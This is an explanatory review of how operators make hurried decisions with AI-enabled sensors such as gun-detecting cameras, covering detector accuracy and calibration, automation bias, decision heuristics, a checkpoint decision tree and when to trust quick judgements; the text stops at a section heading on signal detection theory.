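# Judgement under Time Pressure with AI-Enabled Sensors and Decision Aids

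## What makes a quick decision with an AI sensor difficult?

An AI-enabled sensor is a camera, scanner, radar or similar instrument whose output goes through a machine-learning model before a person sees it. The model detects, classifies, labels or ranks objects. Baggage screeners, pathologists, air-defence crews and drone pilots may all use such sensors, and some of them have only seconds or minutes to act. The operator is the person who makes the decision. An aid is any automated system that gives the operator an alert, a label or a recommendation, including systems that don't use AI, such as smoke alarms. Research on these decisions comes partly from psychology, which has long studied hurried judgement and how people take advice, and partly from engineering, which earlier studied how pilots and plant operators work with automation.

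Suppose a camera system watches the entrance gate of a large public site. It draws a red box around something in a visitor's hand and displays the word "gun". A guard has ten seconds to decide whether to call armed police. If the object is a gun, hesitating loses time that the police may badly need. But if the guard calls and the object is a phone, armed officers will be sent after someone who posed no threat with it.

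With real products, more people share this work. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that checks footage from a school's existing cameras for objects resembling firearms. The company's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold and forward those that pass review to school security staff. School officials then decide whether to bring in the police. The guard at the gate does all of this alone, which makes the example harsher than usual practice but also makes it easier to see where each doubt arises.

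### From the gate to the phone call

The first difficulty is that a gun can be hard to make out in camera footage. In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,616 frames from footage of real robberies and shootings and found that the handguns averaged 16 pixels in size, against 79 for the people. The holder's hand often hid all but the barrel. Motion blurred some images, and at that scale a mobile phone can look like a pistol. Better cameras help somewhat, but the average handgun still measured only 47 pixels in staged footage at full high-definition resolution. A gun under a coat does not appear in the image at all. Other kinds of sensor can make similar mistakes. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), one school switched off a Wi-Fi-based sensor that kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

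The image then goes to a model, usually a neural network trained on pictures in which people had marked the guns. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection, describes the output as a set of detections, each with a box around a place in the image, a class label such as "handgun", and a confidence score. Many detectors first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify those regions. If no proposed region covers the gun, the detector will miss the gun however good its later stages are.

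Detectors do best on images that resemble their training images. Yellapragada and colleagues measured this effect using average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Five detectors trained on part of the real crime footage scored between 43 and 57 for handguns on the rest of it. When the same five designs trained only on staged footage, in which people acted out attacks, they scored between 4 and 12 on the real crimes. The drop is not always this large. On one of the staged collections, detectors that had never trained on it still scored 48 to 61. But a site that buys a detector because it did well in a demonstration with actors may find that it does much worse on real crimes.

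Detectors have improved since 2023. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, reached 100% accuracy on staged video and 92% on real surveillance footage, although their system still marked some similar handheld objects as guns. They had only 100 real videos and used half of them for training, so the 92% rests on a few dozen cases at most, drawn from the same collection as the training videos, and is not an estimate of accuracy at a new gate. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector that found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 images not used in training, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon. Very few visitors to an ordinary gate carry one, so a much larger share of the alerts there would be false, even if the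 detector performed just as well on each image.

A confidence score is much more helpful for a quick decision if it is calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that calibration often fails when conditions change. A model may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to right ones, and the size of the error can differ between classes of object or parts of the image. Restoring calibration is hard without labelled examples from the new conditions. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in current detectors for self-driving vehicles. The usual corrections helped in familiar conditions but failed to adapt to changed ones. The paper's own method, which adjusts each score according to how well the training data covers objects like the one in view, did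 better in both.

A detector can have well-calibrated scores and still be poor at detecting. If half of all flagged objects were guns, a model that gave every one of them a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the guard tell which were guns. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two earlier studies of road scenes. In fog, recalibration improved the scores while the detector kept getting worse at locating objects, and under changed conditions the errors were mainly misses. Both results come from traffic rather than gun detection, but there is no obvious reason to expect a gun detector to do better on a wet evening at the gate.

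The system alerts the guard only when the detector's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more guns but also flags more phones. Omnilert says its software also checks several frames in sequence to reduce false detections, which presumably makes it more likely to miss weapons that show only for a moment. The guard sees only a box and a word, and the word "gun" looks the same whether the score was 0.62 or 0.99. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a system can classify an object only if the object is in its digital library. If the library has no entry for "toy gun" or "cordless drill", the guard will never see those words on the screen.

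The guard may know context that the model lacks, such as that a theatre company is rehearsing on the site today or that a plain-clothes police officer usually comes through at this hour. A new guard may know none of this. Looking for context takes time, and a guard facing a deadline may skip it. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a military strike, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a computer-generated risk score. The analyst reads some of it, skips the rest and confirms the score. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, uses the scene to make a case, and experiments are needed to show how real operators behave.

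People can deceive an AI sensor by hiding a weapon from the camera, or by carrying a replica past it to provoke an alarm. They can also attack the model itself. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention small stickers on stop signs that led self-driving cars to misidentify the signs, and changes to pixel values too slight for a person to notice. Unlike fog or bad light, deception adapts to the defence, so the cases that the system misses may become more common once people learn what they are.

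Even with a perfect detector, the guard would still have a decision to make, because knowing that a visitor has a gun is not enough to know what the visitor is about to do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of doubt irreducible and compares it to tossing a coin. Someone can toss a coin until they are certain it is fair and still not know how the next toss will land. The paper is about military commanders who want to predict an enemy's moves, but the guard is in much the same position with the visitor.

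### Known odds and unknown ones

To calculate the chance that the alert is genuine, the guard would need three figures for this gate, camera and light. The first is the base rate, which is how often the target is present among all the cases examined. Here, that is the share of visitors who carry a gun that the camera could see. The other two are how often the system reports a gun that is there (a hit) and how often it reports one that is not (a false alarm).

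The economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations where the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. The statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction between "small worlds", in which a person knows every option, outcome and probability, and "large worlds", in which some of this is missing. In *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, Volz and Gigerenzer (2012) build on both distinctions to argue that the best method for a small world is generally not the best for a large one, where a heuristic often predicts better. A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that deliberately or habitually ignores part of the information, such as "If the hand is empty on the live video, do not call". Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017) state the claim more carefully, saying that heuristics can beat complex calculation when the uncertainty does not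 lend itself to calculation and the rule suits its environment.

The decision at the gate involves both risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. A site that logs its alerts will learn its false-alarm rate within months, and that part of the problem becomes ordinary risk. The hit rate is harder to learn because real guns are rare, and when the system misses one, probably nobody notices and nothing is logged. There are no known odds for what the visitor intends. Volz and Gigerenzer allow for calculating whatever part of a problem is known, which seems sensible here. The danger is that a figure like "0.93" beside the red box, measured on other images in another place, makes the whole decision look like a small world, in which all the odds are known.

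Time pressure means having less time than one would choose to take, usually because of a deadline. A ten-second deadline puts pressure on a guard who wants a minute to decide, but not on one who needs only two seconds. More time would help with some doubts more than others. A second camera angle may show that what looked like a gun is a phone, but another fifty seconds of video may reveal nothing about intent. In ten seconds, the guard can look again at the live picture or radio a colleague near the gate, but probably not both.

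### What the aid leaves for the operator to do

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. Their model distinguishes four functions that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For quick decisions with sensors, a slightly simpler division is enough, between aids that filter what the operator sees, aids that label it and aids that recommend an action.

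Suppose the site has forty cameras and the guard's screen shows only the feeds in which the model has found something. If the model misses a gun on camera 31, the guard never sees that feed. Even a skilled and careful guard can't catch the mistake unless somebody also checks the feeds that the model filters out.

When a labelling aid shows the scene with the word "gun" attached, the guard's job becomes checking the label against the picture. This check is more useful when the picture is detailed (16 pixels may show too little) and when the guard forms a view of the object instead of only looking for signs that the label is right.

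If the screen reads "call armed police", the aid is making a recommendation, which includes a judgement about consequences as well as about the object. Somebody decided in advance how many needless police calls are acceptable for one early response to a real attack. The guard has only ten seconds to decide whether that trade-off suits the case at hand, where there may be a crowd of children near the gate. Many real systems do more than one of these jobs. The gate camera filters by raising no alert for most visitors, and it labels the few it flags. If the site's rules require a call for every "gun" label, the label also works as a recommendation.

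Reliance is how far an operator's decisions follow the aid, and researchers measure it by what operators do rather than how much they say they trust the aid. Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Even a sensible operator will over-rely now and then, because following a mostly accurate aid sometimes means following it when it is wrong. One bad decision therefore does not show that the operator generally uses the aid badly.

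Automation bias is a narrower problem, in which operators use the aid's output instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves. It can lead to commission errors, in which the operator acts on wrong advice. Labels and recommendations make these more likely. It can also lead to omission errors, in which the operator misses something because the aid did not flag it. Filters make omission errors more likely and may make them unavoidable.

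### The aid, the guard and the pair

A guard's accuracy when working with a detector can't be calculated from the seller's accuracy figure for the detector and a trainer's test of the guard without it. Suppose the detector gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and the guard, working alone, also gets 10 wrong. If they fail on the same 10 images, they agree on every image, and choosing between them cannot reduce the errors. If they fail on different images, they disagree on 20, and the number of errors depends on whose answer the guard chooses each time. The guard could make no errors by always choosing correctly, or 20 by always choosing wrongly, which is twice as many as either makes alone.

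Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what the human and the machine can do "as a single system within a given context". In some contexts, the aid can make no difference. In experiments that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in 2024, trainee officers watched filmed scenes and decided whether to shoot. Sometimes the screen showed labels that imitated the output of a vision system, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the officers' choices in these fairly simple scenes. The officers apparently trusted their own eyes, so the aid's accuracy would have mattered little.

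Tests of a guard working with a detector should also include the deadline. The detector may be equally accurate whether the guard has ten seconds or sixty, but the guard probably isn't, and reading the alert uses up some of the ten. An untimed test may therefore reveal little about how well the two perform together at the gate. Even a good joint judgement still has to reach the people who act on it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), reviewers cancelled a gun alert at a Maryland high school within about two minutes, but police still came to the school.

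## How do people judge when time is short, and when do their shortcuts work?

Much of what psychologists know about hurried judgement comes from people who look at the evidence themselves without an aid, like a guard at a gate who has ten seconds to work out what a visitor is holding and no detector to help. People respond to a deadline in three main ways: they work faster, they use fewer cues, and they switch to a simpler strategy. A cue is any piece of information that bears on the answer, such as the outline of the object or the way the visitor is walking.

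Psychologists have argued for decades over how much harm mental shortcuts do. Some have collected many cases in which simple rules match or beat careful calculation, while others have collected many in which such rules lead to predictable mistakes.

### What a deadline changes

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, began with a computer simulation. They broke each decision strategy into small steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or dropping an option, and represented a deadline by limiting the number of steps. Each problem had two, five or eight options, described by two, five or eight attributes.

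The most thorough strategy was weighted adding, which multiplies an option's value on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Elimination by aspects takes about half as many steps. It starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option is left. The lexicographic rule is shorter still, because it picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and considers the next attribute only to break a tie.

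Payne and colleagues scored the choices on a scale where 1 is as good as weighted adding with no deadline and 0 is no better than picking at random. With a limit of 150 steps, weighted adding still scored about 0.9. With 50 steps, it scored between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the type of problem, while elimination by aspects scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Weighted adding takes about 400 steps to finish the largest problems, so after 50 it has covered only about one option in eight, whereas elimination by aspects involves a quick look at every option.

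No shortcut was best in every case, though. In problems where the attributes were about equally important and some options were worse than others in every respect, adding up the values without weights scored 0.72 under the tightest time limit, compared with 0.49 for elimination by aspects.

Payne and colleagues then studied how 16 students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and at the end the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Boxes on a screen hid the payoffs and probabilities. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the program could record what each student looked at and for how long. The students had unlimited time for half of their choices and 15 seconds for the others. Earlier volunteers had taken about 50 seconds per choice without a time limit.

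With 15 seconds, participants opened about 17 boxes instead of 35, and looked at each for half a second instead of two-thirds of a second. They gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely payoff (40% against 37%). They also moved a little more often from gamble to gamble along the same attribute, as someone using elimination by aspects would. The evidence for this change of strategy was weaker than the rest, since one measure narrowly missed statistical significance, though another reached it.

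Ten other students had a milder deadline of 25 seconds. They worked faster too, but they concentrated on the most likely payoff only slightly more than before and showed no change of strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people speed up first, then narrow their attention, and change strategy only when the deadline is severe. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small groups, and no student faced both deadlines.

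The 15-second deadline hurt accuracy only at first. In the first half of the session, the students scored 0.33 under the deadline and 0.63 without it. In the second half, they scored 0.63 under the deadline and 0.61 without it. They had learned to work within the time limit, although nobody had told them which choices were good.

Choices between gambles are partly a matter of taste, but a similar pattern appears in questions with a right answer. *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003) describes a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Rieskamp and Hoffrage in which people had to judge which of four companies was most profitable from six cues, such as share capital and number of employees. Under high time pressure, people matched the time they spent on each cue more closely to its usefulness, and they tended to compare the companies one cue at a time. In Rieskamp and Hoffrage's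 *Inferences under time pressure* (2008), the lexicographic rule best predicted people's answers under high time pressure, and a weighted sum of all the cues predicted them best under low pressure. It made no difference whether the experimenters set a time limit or made slowness costly. *When time is money* (1996) also reports that people generally adapted when delay cost them something, but with some failures.

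Part of this narrowing may come from the laboratory equipment. Opening boxes one at a time is slow, so people may give up on cues that would be easy to use if they were all in view. In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing* (2008), people could weigh and combine all the cues very quickly when the experimenters laid the information out openly. A guard who has to click through camera feeds is in much the same position as the Duke students, but one who sees the whole scene at a glance may use more cues than they did.

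People can also decide faster by settling for less evidence. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews models in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then commits to an answer. A deadline may lower the threshold. Stress, which often comes with a deadline, can make people consider fewer alternatives and hold more firmly to their first choice.

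### How fire commanders decide

People doing urgent work are seldom given a list of options and their attributes. In *Cue Integration in Dynamic Decision Making*, Rehak, Taylor and colleagues (2010) reviewed research for the Canadian military on how people combine cues while a situation is changing. They found few studies of this and had to infer much from studies of simpler tasks. The psychologist Gary Klein asked people who make such decisions for a living how they do it.

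For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. They examined 156 decision points and found signs that the commander had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type and immediately known the usual response.

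Klein's recognition-primed decision model sets out how this works:

1. The commander notices a few cues and recognises the situation as an example of a familiar type.
2. With that recognition come a typical action, a realistic goal, a sense of which cues to watch, and expectations about what will happen next.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the action in this building, with this crew.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and if the flaw won't go away, moves on to the next most typical action.
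5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reconsiders what type of situation it is.

In easy cases, the commander acts without first imagining how the action would play out. The commander never needs to ask whether an action is the best available, only whether it will work, and this saves a great deal of time.

In one of Klein's best-known cases, from *Sources of Power* (1998), a fire did not behave as a lieutenant expected. The lieutenant had led a crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without being able to say why. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement that nobody had known about.

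In such interviews, people recall the incidents that went well or were dramatic, and they may describe their reasoning as neater than it was. A commander who briefly weighed two options might recall only the one they chose. The interviews also do not measure how often recognition leads to the wrong decision. They do support the fairly modest claim that experienced people often make urgent decisions without comparing options, which fits what the laboratory studies found about people under severe deadlines.

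Recognising a situation quickly depends on experience of similar cases. A guard who has watched the same gate for ten years may see at once that a visitor is an electrician with a drill, but a guard in their first week lacks that experience and needs another shortcut.

### Take-the-best and fast-and-frugal trees

Gigerenzer and colleagues have tried to write shortcuts down precisely enough for a computer to run them, which makes it possible to test how well they do. Their best-known rule is take-the-best. It decides which of two options has more of something, such as which of two companies will earn the larger profit. It ranks cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right option among the pairs where it tells the two apart. If a cue favours one option in 100 pairs and is right in 80 of them, its validity is 0.8. The rule runs as follows:

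1. If only one of the two options is familiar, choose that one.
2. If both are familiar, compare them on the most valid cue.
3. If the cue favours one option, choose it and stop.
4. If it does not, go on to the next most valid cue. If the cues run out, guess.

Suppose two visitors look suspicious at the same moment and the guard can zoom in on only one. Experience at this gate suggests that the most valid cue is a shooting grip on the object, followed by hurrying towards the crowd. If only one visitor has the grip, the guard zooms in on that visitor and ignores the other cues. If both have it, the guard checks which of them is hurrying.

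Take-the-best ignores the later cues even if all of them point the other way. This makes no difference to the choice when each cue outweighs all the later ones together. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for instance, the last three cues add up to only 7 and can never overturn the first, so take-the-best and weighted adding always agree. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3, they will often disagree, and take-the-best will be wrong more often than weighted adding if the weights are right.

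Take-the-best describes how some people decide some of the time, mostly when more information is expensive. Newell and Shanks describe experiments by the psychologist Bröder (2000) in which volunteers bought information before predicting which of two shares would do better. About 65% of them behaved as take-the-best predicts when information was expensive, compared with about 15% when it was cheap or free. In their own experiments, Newell and Shanks found that people used take-the-best more when information cost more and when they knew the validities in advance. But many people kept buying information after they had found a cue that separated the two shares, which the rule forbids. A deadline also makes it harder to keep looking for information.

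A fast-and-frugal tree sorts single cases into two classes, which is closer to the guard's job. It is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each with at least one answer that ends the process with a decision. Green and Mehr published one in 1997 for deciding whether a patient with chest pain goes to the coronary care unit. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for a particular change and sends the patient to the unit if it is there. If it is not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, the doctor checks a few further risk factors and sends the patient to the unit if any are present.

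The order of the exits determines which mistakes the tree will mostly make. The heart tree sends a patient to intensive care after a single bad sign, so it will miss few heart attacks but fill some beds needlessly. A tree for the gate that began "If the visitor is a known member of staff, do not call" would tend to make the opposite mistake: it would prevent many false alarms but miss an armed employee.

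Some experts seem to decide in ways that a very short rule can imitate. In *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making*, Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) worked with British Army experts to draw up a three-cue rule for infantry decisions, and it predicted around 80% of the experts' decisions. This does not prove that the experts used those three cues, since a different process can lead to the same answers. In *Naturalistic Heuristics for Decision Making*, Keller, Cokely and colleagues (2010) see the two lines of research as complementary, because Klein's approach shows what experts do in their own settings and trees provide a precise way to write some of it down.

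### Why fewer cues can predict better

For statistical reasons, a rule that people learn from a limited number of past cases can gain by ignoring information.

Imagine that a hundred similar sites each learn a rule from their own small set of records and use it to predict the same quantity. The average squared error of their predictions has three parts:

Error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the average of all the sites' predictions and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their own average because the rule was fitted to different records at each site. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict. Suppose the true value is 10. A crude rule that gives 12 at every site has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error, leaving noise aside, is 4. A flexible rule gives 7 at half of the sites and 13 at the other half. Its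 average is 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9, which makes its squared error larger than the crude rule's.

Small samples make variance large because chance patterns look like real ones. Suppose a site has records of only four real guns. A cue unrelated to guns but present in half of all cases, such as a dark jacket, has a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing in all four. Anyone who examines sixteen such cues should expect one of them to look like a perfect sign of a gun. A rule that leaves out the jacket avoids this error. As the records grow, such coincidences become rare, and ignoring cues no longer helps.

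Tests on real data show roughly this pattern, although the differences are smaller than the theory might suggest. *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (Keller and Katsikopoulos, 2016) brings together several of these tests. On 20 data sets from fields such as biology, health and transport, a lexicographic rule and linear regression each chose the right one of two options 76% of the time when trained on half of the data. The simple rules did better when the training sets were only 3% to 15% of the data. With the smallest training sets, the best method was to count the cues in favour of each option without weighting them.

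Simple rules did less well at sorting cases into classes. Across 30 data sets, the best standard statistical model was 82% accurate when the training sets were large, compared with 78% for the best simple rule. With the smallest training sets, the gap narrowed to 76% against 75%, but the simple rule was never more accurate. This comparison is more relevant to the guard, whose task is also to sort cases. It suggests that a fast-and-frugal tree would make the guard slightly less accurate but save a lot of time.

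How well a simple rule works also varies widely from problem to problem. In a study of 51 data sets by Şimşek (2013), the best lexicographic rule averaged 78%, one point behind regression, but its score ranged from 40% on one data set to 92% on another. A person who chooses a simple rule because such rules do well on average may therefore be using it on the wrong problem. In one encouraging result on detecting buried munitions, a fast-and-frugal tree found every unexploded munition among 216 objects at a site in Alabama, with false alarms on 3% of the other objects. It matched a much more complex machine-learning method.

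### A tree for military checkpoints

Soldiers at a checkpoint have a problem much like the guard's. When a car approaches, they have seconds to judge whether the driver is a suicide bomber. Gregory (2019) writes in *Dangerous feelings* that soldiers at coalition checkpoints in Iraq were at one point killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day.

Keller and Katsikopoulos designed a fast-and-frugal tree for this decision. They drew it from military literature and from interviews with German armed forces instructors and other experienced personnel, before they had any incident data to test it on. The soldier works through three questions:

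1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as non-hostile.
2. If the driver is alone, does the vehicle slow down, stop or move aside when the soldier signals? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. If it does, is there any further sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile. If not, treat it as non-hostile.

The question about passengers comes first because the experts agreed that insurgents would not waste two attackers on one car. The answer is also visible at a glance and is enough to decide most cases.

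Keller and Katsikopoulos tested the tree on 1,060 reports, published by WikiLeaks, of vehicles approaching NATO forces in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. Seven of the incidents were suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, the people in the vehicle turned out not to be hostile, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The table shows how Keller and Katsikopoulos divide these 1,053 incidents.

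| Vehicle | Incidents | Vehicles the tree would call hostile | Civilians injured or killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, did not comply | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complied, no further sign of threat | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complied, further sign of threat | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties by more than 60%, from 204 to 78. But the 204 are people whom soldiers hurt or killed, while the 78 are cars that the tree would wrongly call hostile, each with one person inside. Comparing them assumes that soldiers would have hurt or killed the driver of every car the tree flagged and nobody else. This overstates casualties in the flagged cars, because soldiers actually hurt or killed only 13 people in those 78 incidents. It also leaves out any casualties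 among the other 975 vehicles. Soldiers would still have needed those vehicles to stop, and incidents in which they went no further than a warning shot left 33 civilians injured or dead. The true reduction could therefore be larger or smaller than 60%.

The soldiers in the reports were already using a heuristic based on whether the vehicle complied. They almost always moved to a more forceful measure when it did not, and always stopped escalating when it did. The comparison is therefore between two simple rules, and the tree's advantage comes from checking a better cue before compliance. Across the 1,053 incidents, the tree would have needed only 1.2 cues on average.

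Much less is known about how many attackers the tree would catch. The seven attack reports each mention a single attacker and almost nothing else about the vehicle, so they can't be used to test the second and third questions. Seven cases are very few even for testing the first question. If a third of all attackers travelled in pairs, there would still be about a 6% chance that seven attacks in a row would each involve a lone attacker. Attackers can also learn. Keller and Katsikopoulos raise the possibility that insurgents would start putting two people in the car, and answer that soldiers could then change the tree. Soldiers would probably do so only after some attacks had succeeded.

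The reports also leave out every vehicle that caused no concern after the first signal to stop, so they can't be used to estimate how often the tree would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic. According to Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths*, the operations researcher Raimo Hämäläinen thought the format showed promise for saving lives. That seems fair for a design that has been checked against past reports. Only a trial in which soldiers use the tree under pressure could show whether they can count the people in an oncoming car at night and whether they would trust its answer.

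### When shortcuts mislead

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "heuristic" more loosely, to mean a mental habit that usually serves people well but leads to errors in a predictable direction. Three of these habits matter particularly when someone has to judge what a sensor has picked up.

People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut Tversky and Kahneman called availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of men's and women's names and thought it contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names. A guard who saw a shooting on last night's news will find it easier to imagine one at the gate this morning, though the chance of one there has hardly changed.

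People also neglect base rates. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Without a description, people used these proportions correctly. But when they read one that fitted an engineer and a lawyer equally well, both groups put the chance that the person was an engineer at about one half. The description was uninformative, so they should have kept to the proportions. The guard is tempted to make the same mistake because the object on the screen is more vivid than a statistic about how rare guns are.

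Another shortcut is anchoring, which means estimating by adjusting from a starting number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications and had to guess the final product from that partial result.

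Both groups adjusted in the right direction but stopped far too soon. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) offers an explanation for cases in which people start from a number of their own that they know is wrong. They adjust until they reach the near edge of the range that seems plausible, and stop there unless they are able and willing to keep looking. Time pressure takes away the chance to keep looking. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. The researchers interpret this as a sensible trade between speed and accuracy. It may well be, but stopping early for good reasons still leaves the answer too close to the anchor. A guard's first impression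 or an aid's advice can work as an anchor of this kind.

Time pressure also makes some errors in judging probability worse. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, asked people to estimate their chance of winning imaginary raffles. If someone holds 20 of 80 tickets, the chance is one in four no matter how the other players share the remaining 60. But people tend to compare their own tickets with those of the strongest rival, so they feel more likely to win when the 60 are spread among many players than when one player holds 50 of them. People relied on this comparison more under time pressure. In the guard's case, the rivals are all the harmless things the object could be. "Gun" may look more likely than any one of "phone", "drill", "torch" or "umbrella", and still be less likely than all of them together.

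Gigerenzer's school and that of Kahneman and Tversky agree more than their disputes suggest. The elimination rule in the simulation by Payne and colleagues comes from Tversky, and a fast-and-frugal tree can include a base rate, as the checkpoint tree roughly does by treating most vehicles as harmless from the start. The two schools disagree mainly about how often everyday shortcuts suit the situations in which people use them. Counting successes and failures in the laboratory can't settle that, because each side chooses its own problems.

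### When to trust a quick judgement

After several years of trying to find out where they disagreed, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that a quick judgement from experience deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for cues to reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is no substitute for either condition, because people without skill can feel just as sure of themselves as skilled people.

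A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds stay the same from night to night and good players learn them. Fire commanders can also learn from experience, because fires follow physical laws and a commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. Kahneman and Klein contrast fire commanders with people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts, whose useful cues are too weak for experience to help much.

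These conditions explain much of the evidence above. The Duke students got better under a 15-second deadline without any feedback, but the screen showed every payoff and probability, so they only had to learn to use their time. The volunteers in the first experiment by Newell and Shanks had a harder job. They had to work out from 60 practice predictions which cues were most useful, but the validities were close (0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69) and even a good prediction often turned out wrong, so they learned the order only roughly. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the answer, so no amount of experience could have made it a useful cue.

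Feedback at the checkpoints was scarce and could easily mislead. A soldier who fired a warning shot at a car that did not comply would usually see it stop, and might take this as proof that the shot had been necessary. Nearly all drivers were harmless, and a soldier could serve a whole tour without meeting an attacker. Long experience in such a place may make soldiers more confident in a rule without improving it.

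Operators of an AI-enabled sensor need to know the scene, meaning who comes through the gate and what they carry. They also need to know what the sensor's mistakes look like and when it tends to make them. The conditions apply separately to each kind of knowledge. The scene is often fairly regular. Delivery drivers carry scanners and electricians carry drills, and both will still do so next year.

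Learning from experience with the sensor is less dependable. Suppose it raises two false alarms a day and its supplier updates the model every three months. Between updates, the guard will see about 180 false alarms, which is enough to learn that umbrellas set it off in the rain if someone always checks what the object was. But misses usually go unnoticed, so the guard can become a good judge of the sensor's false alarms and still know little about which guns it misses. An update may also stop the false alarms from umbrellas and introduce new ones from hairdryers, so what the guard has learned about the sensor may no longer apply.

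People are not good at noticing such changes. Edmunds, Harris and Osman (2022), in *Applying Insights on Categorisation, Communication, and Dynamic Decision-Making*, review research on naval operators, who seem to use a small subset of the available cues to sort nearby ships and aircraft into categories such as neutral or possibly hostile. They also cover laboratory experiments in which the rule separating two categories changed partway through. Participants adapted slowly, made little use of what they already knew, and in some experiments failed to notice the change at all. Edmunds and colleagues suggest, very tentatively, that operators at sea might also miss a change and be too confident as a result. The participants were usually told after every trial whether they had been right, while the guard would have to notice the same sort of change with far less feedback.

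Some updates change only the speed of the software, and when an update changes the sensor's errors, the supplier can tell operators which have become more or less common. If nobody tells them, an operator who knows the gate well and has used the sensor for years may meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions when judging the visitor but neither when judging the alert.

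## How much should an operator rely on an imperfect aid?

Even if the supplier tells the guard how often the sensor is wrong, the guard still has to decide how far to follow it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people can tell an aid's correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. That is a good aim, but no guard could achieve it every time, since a blurred picture may not show whether the alert is right. A fairer standard is what an ideal operator would do with the same picture, alert and knowledge of the error rates. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate this.

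### Sensitivity and the criterion

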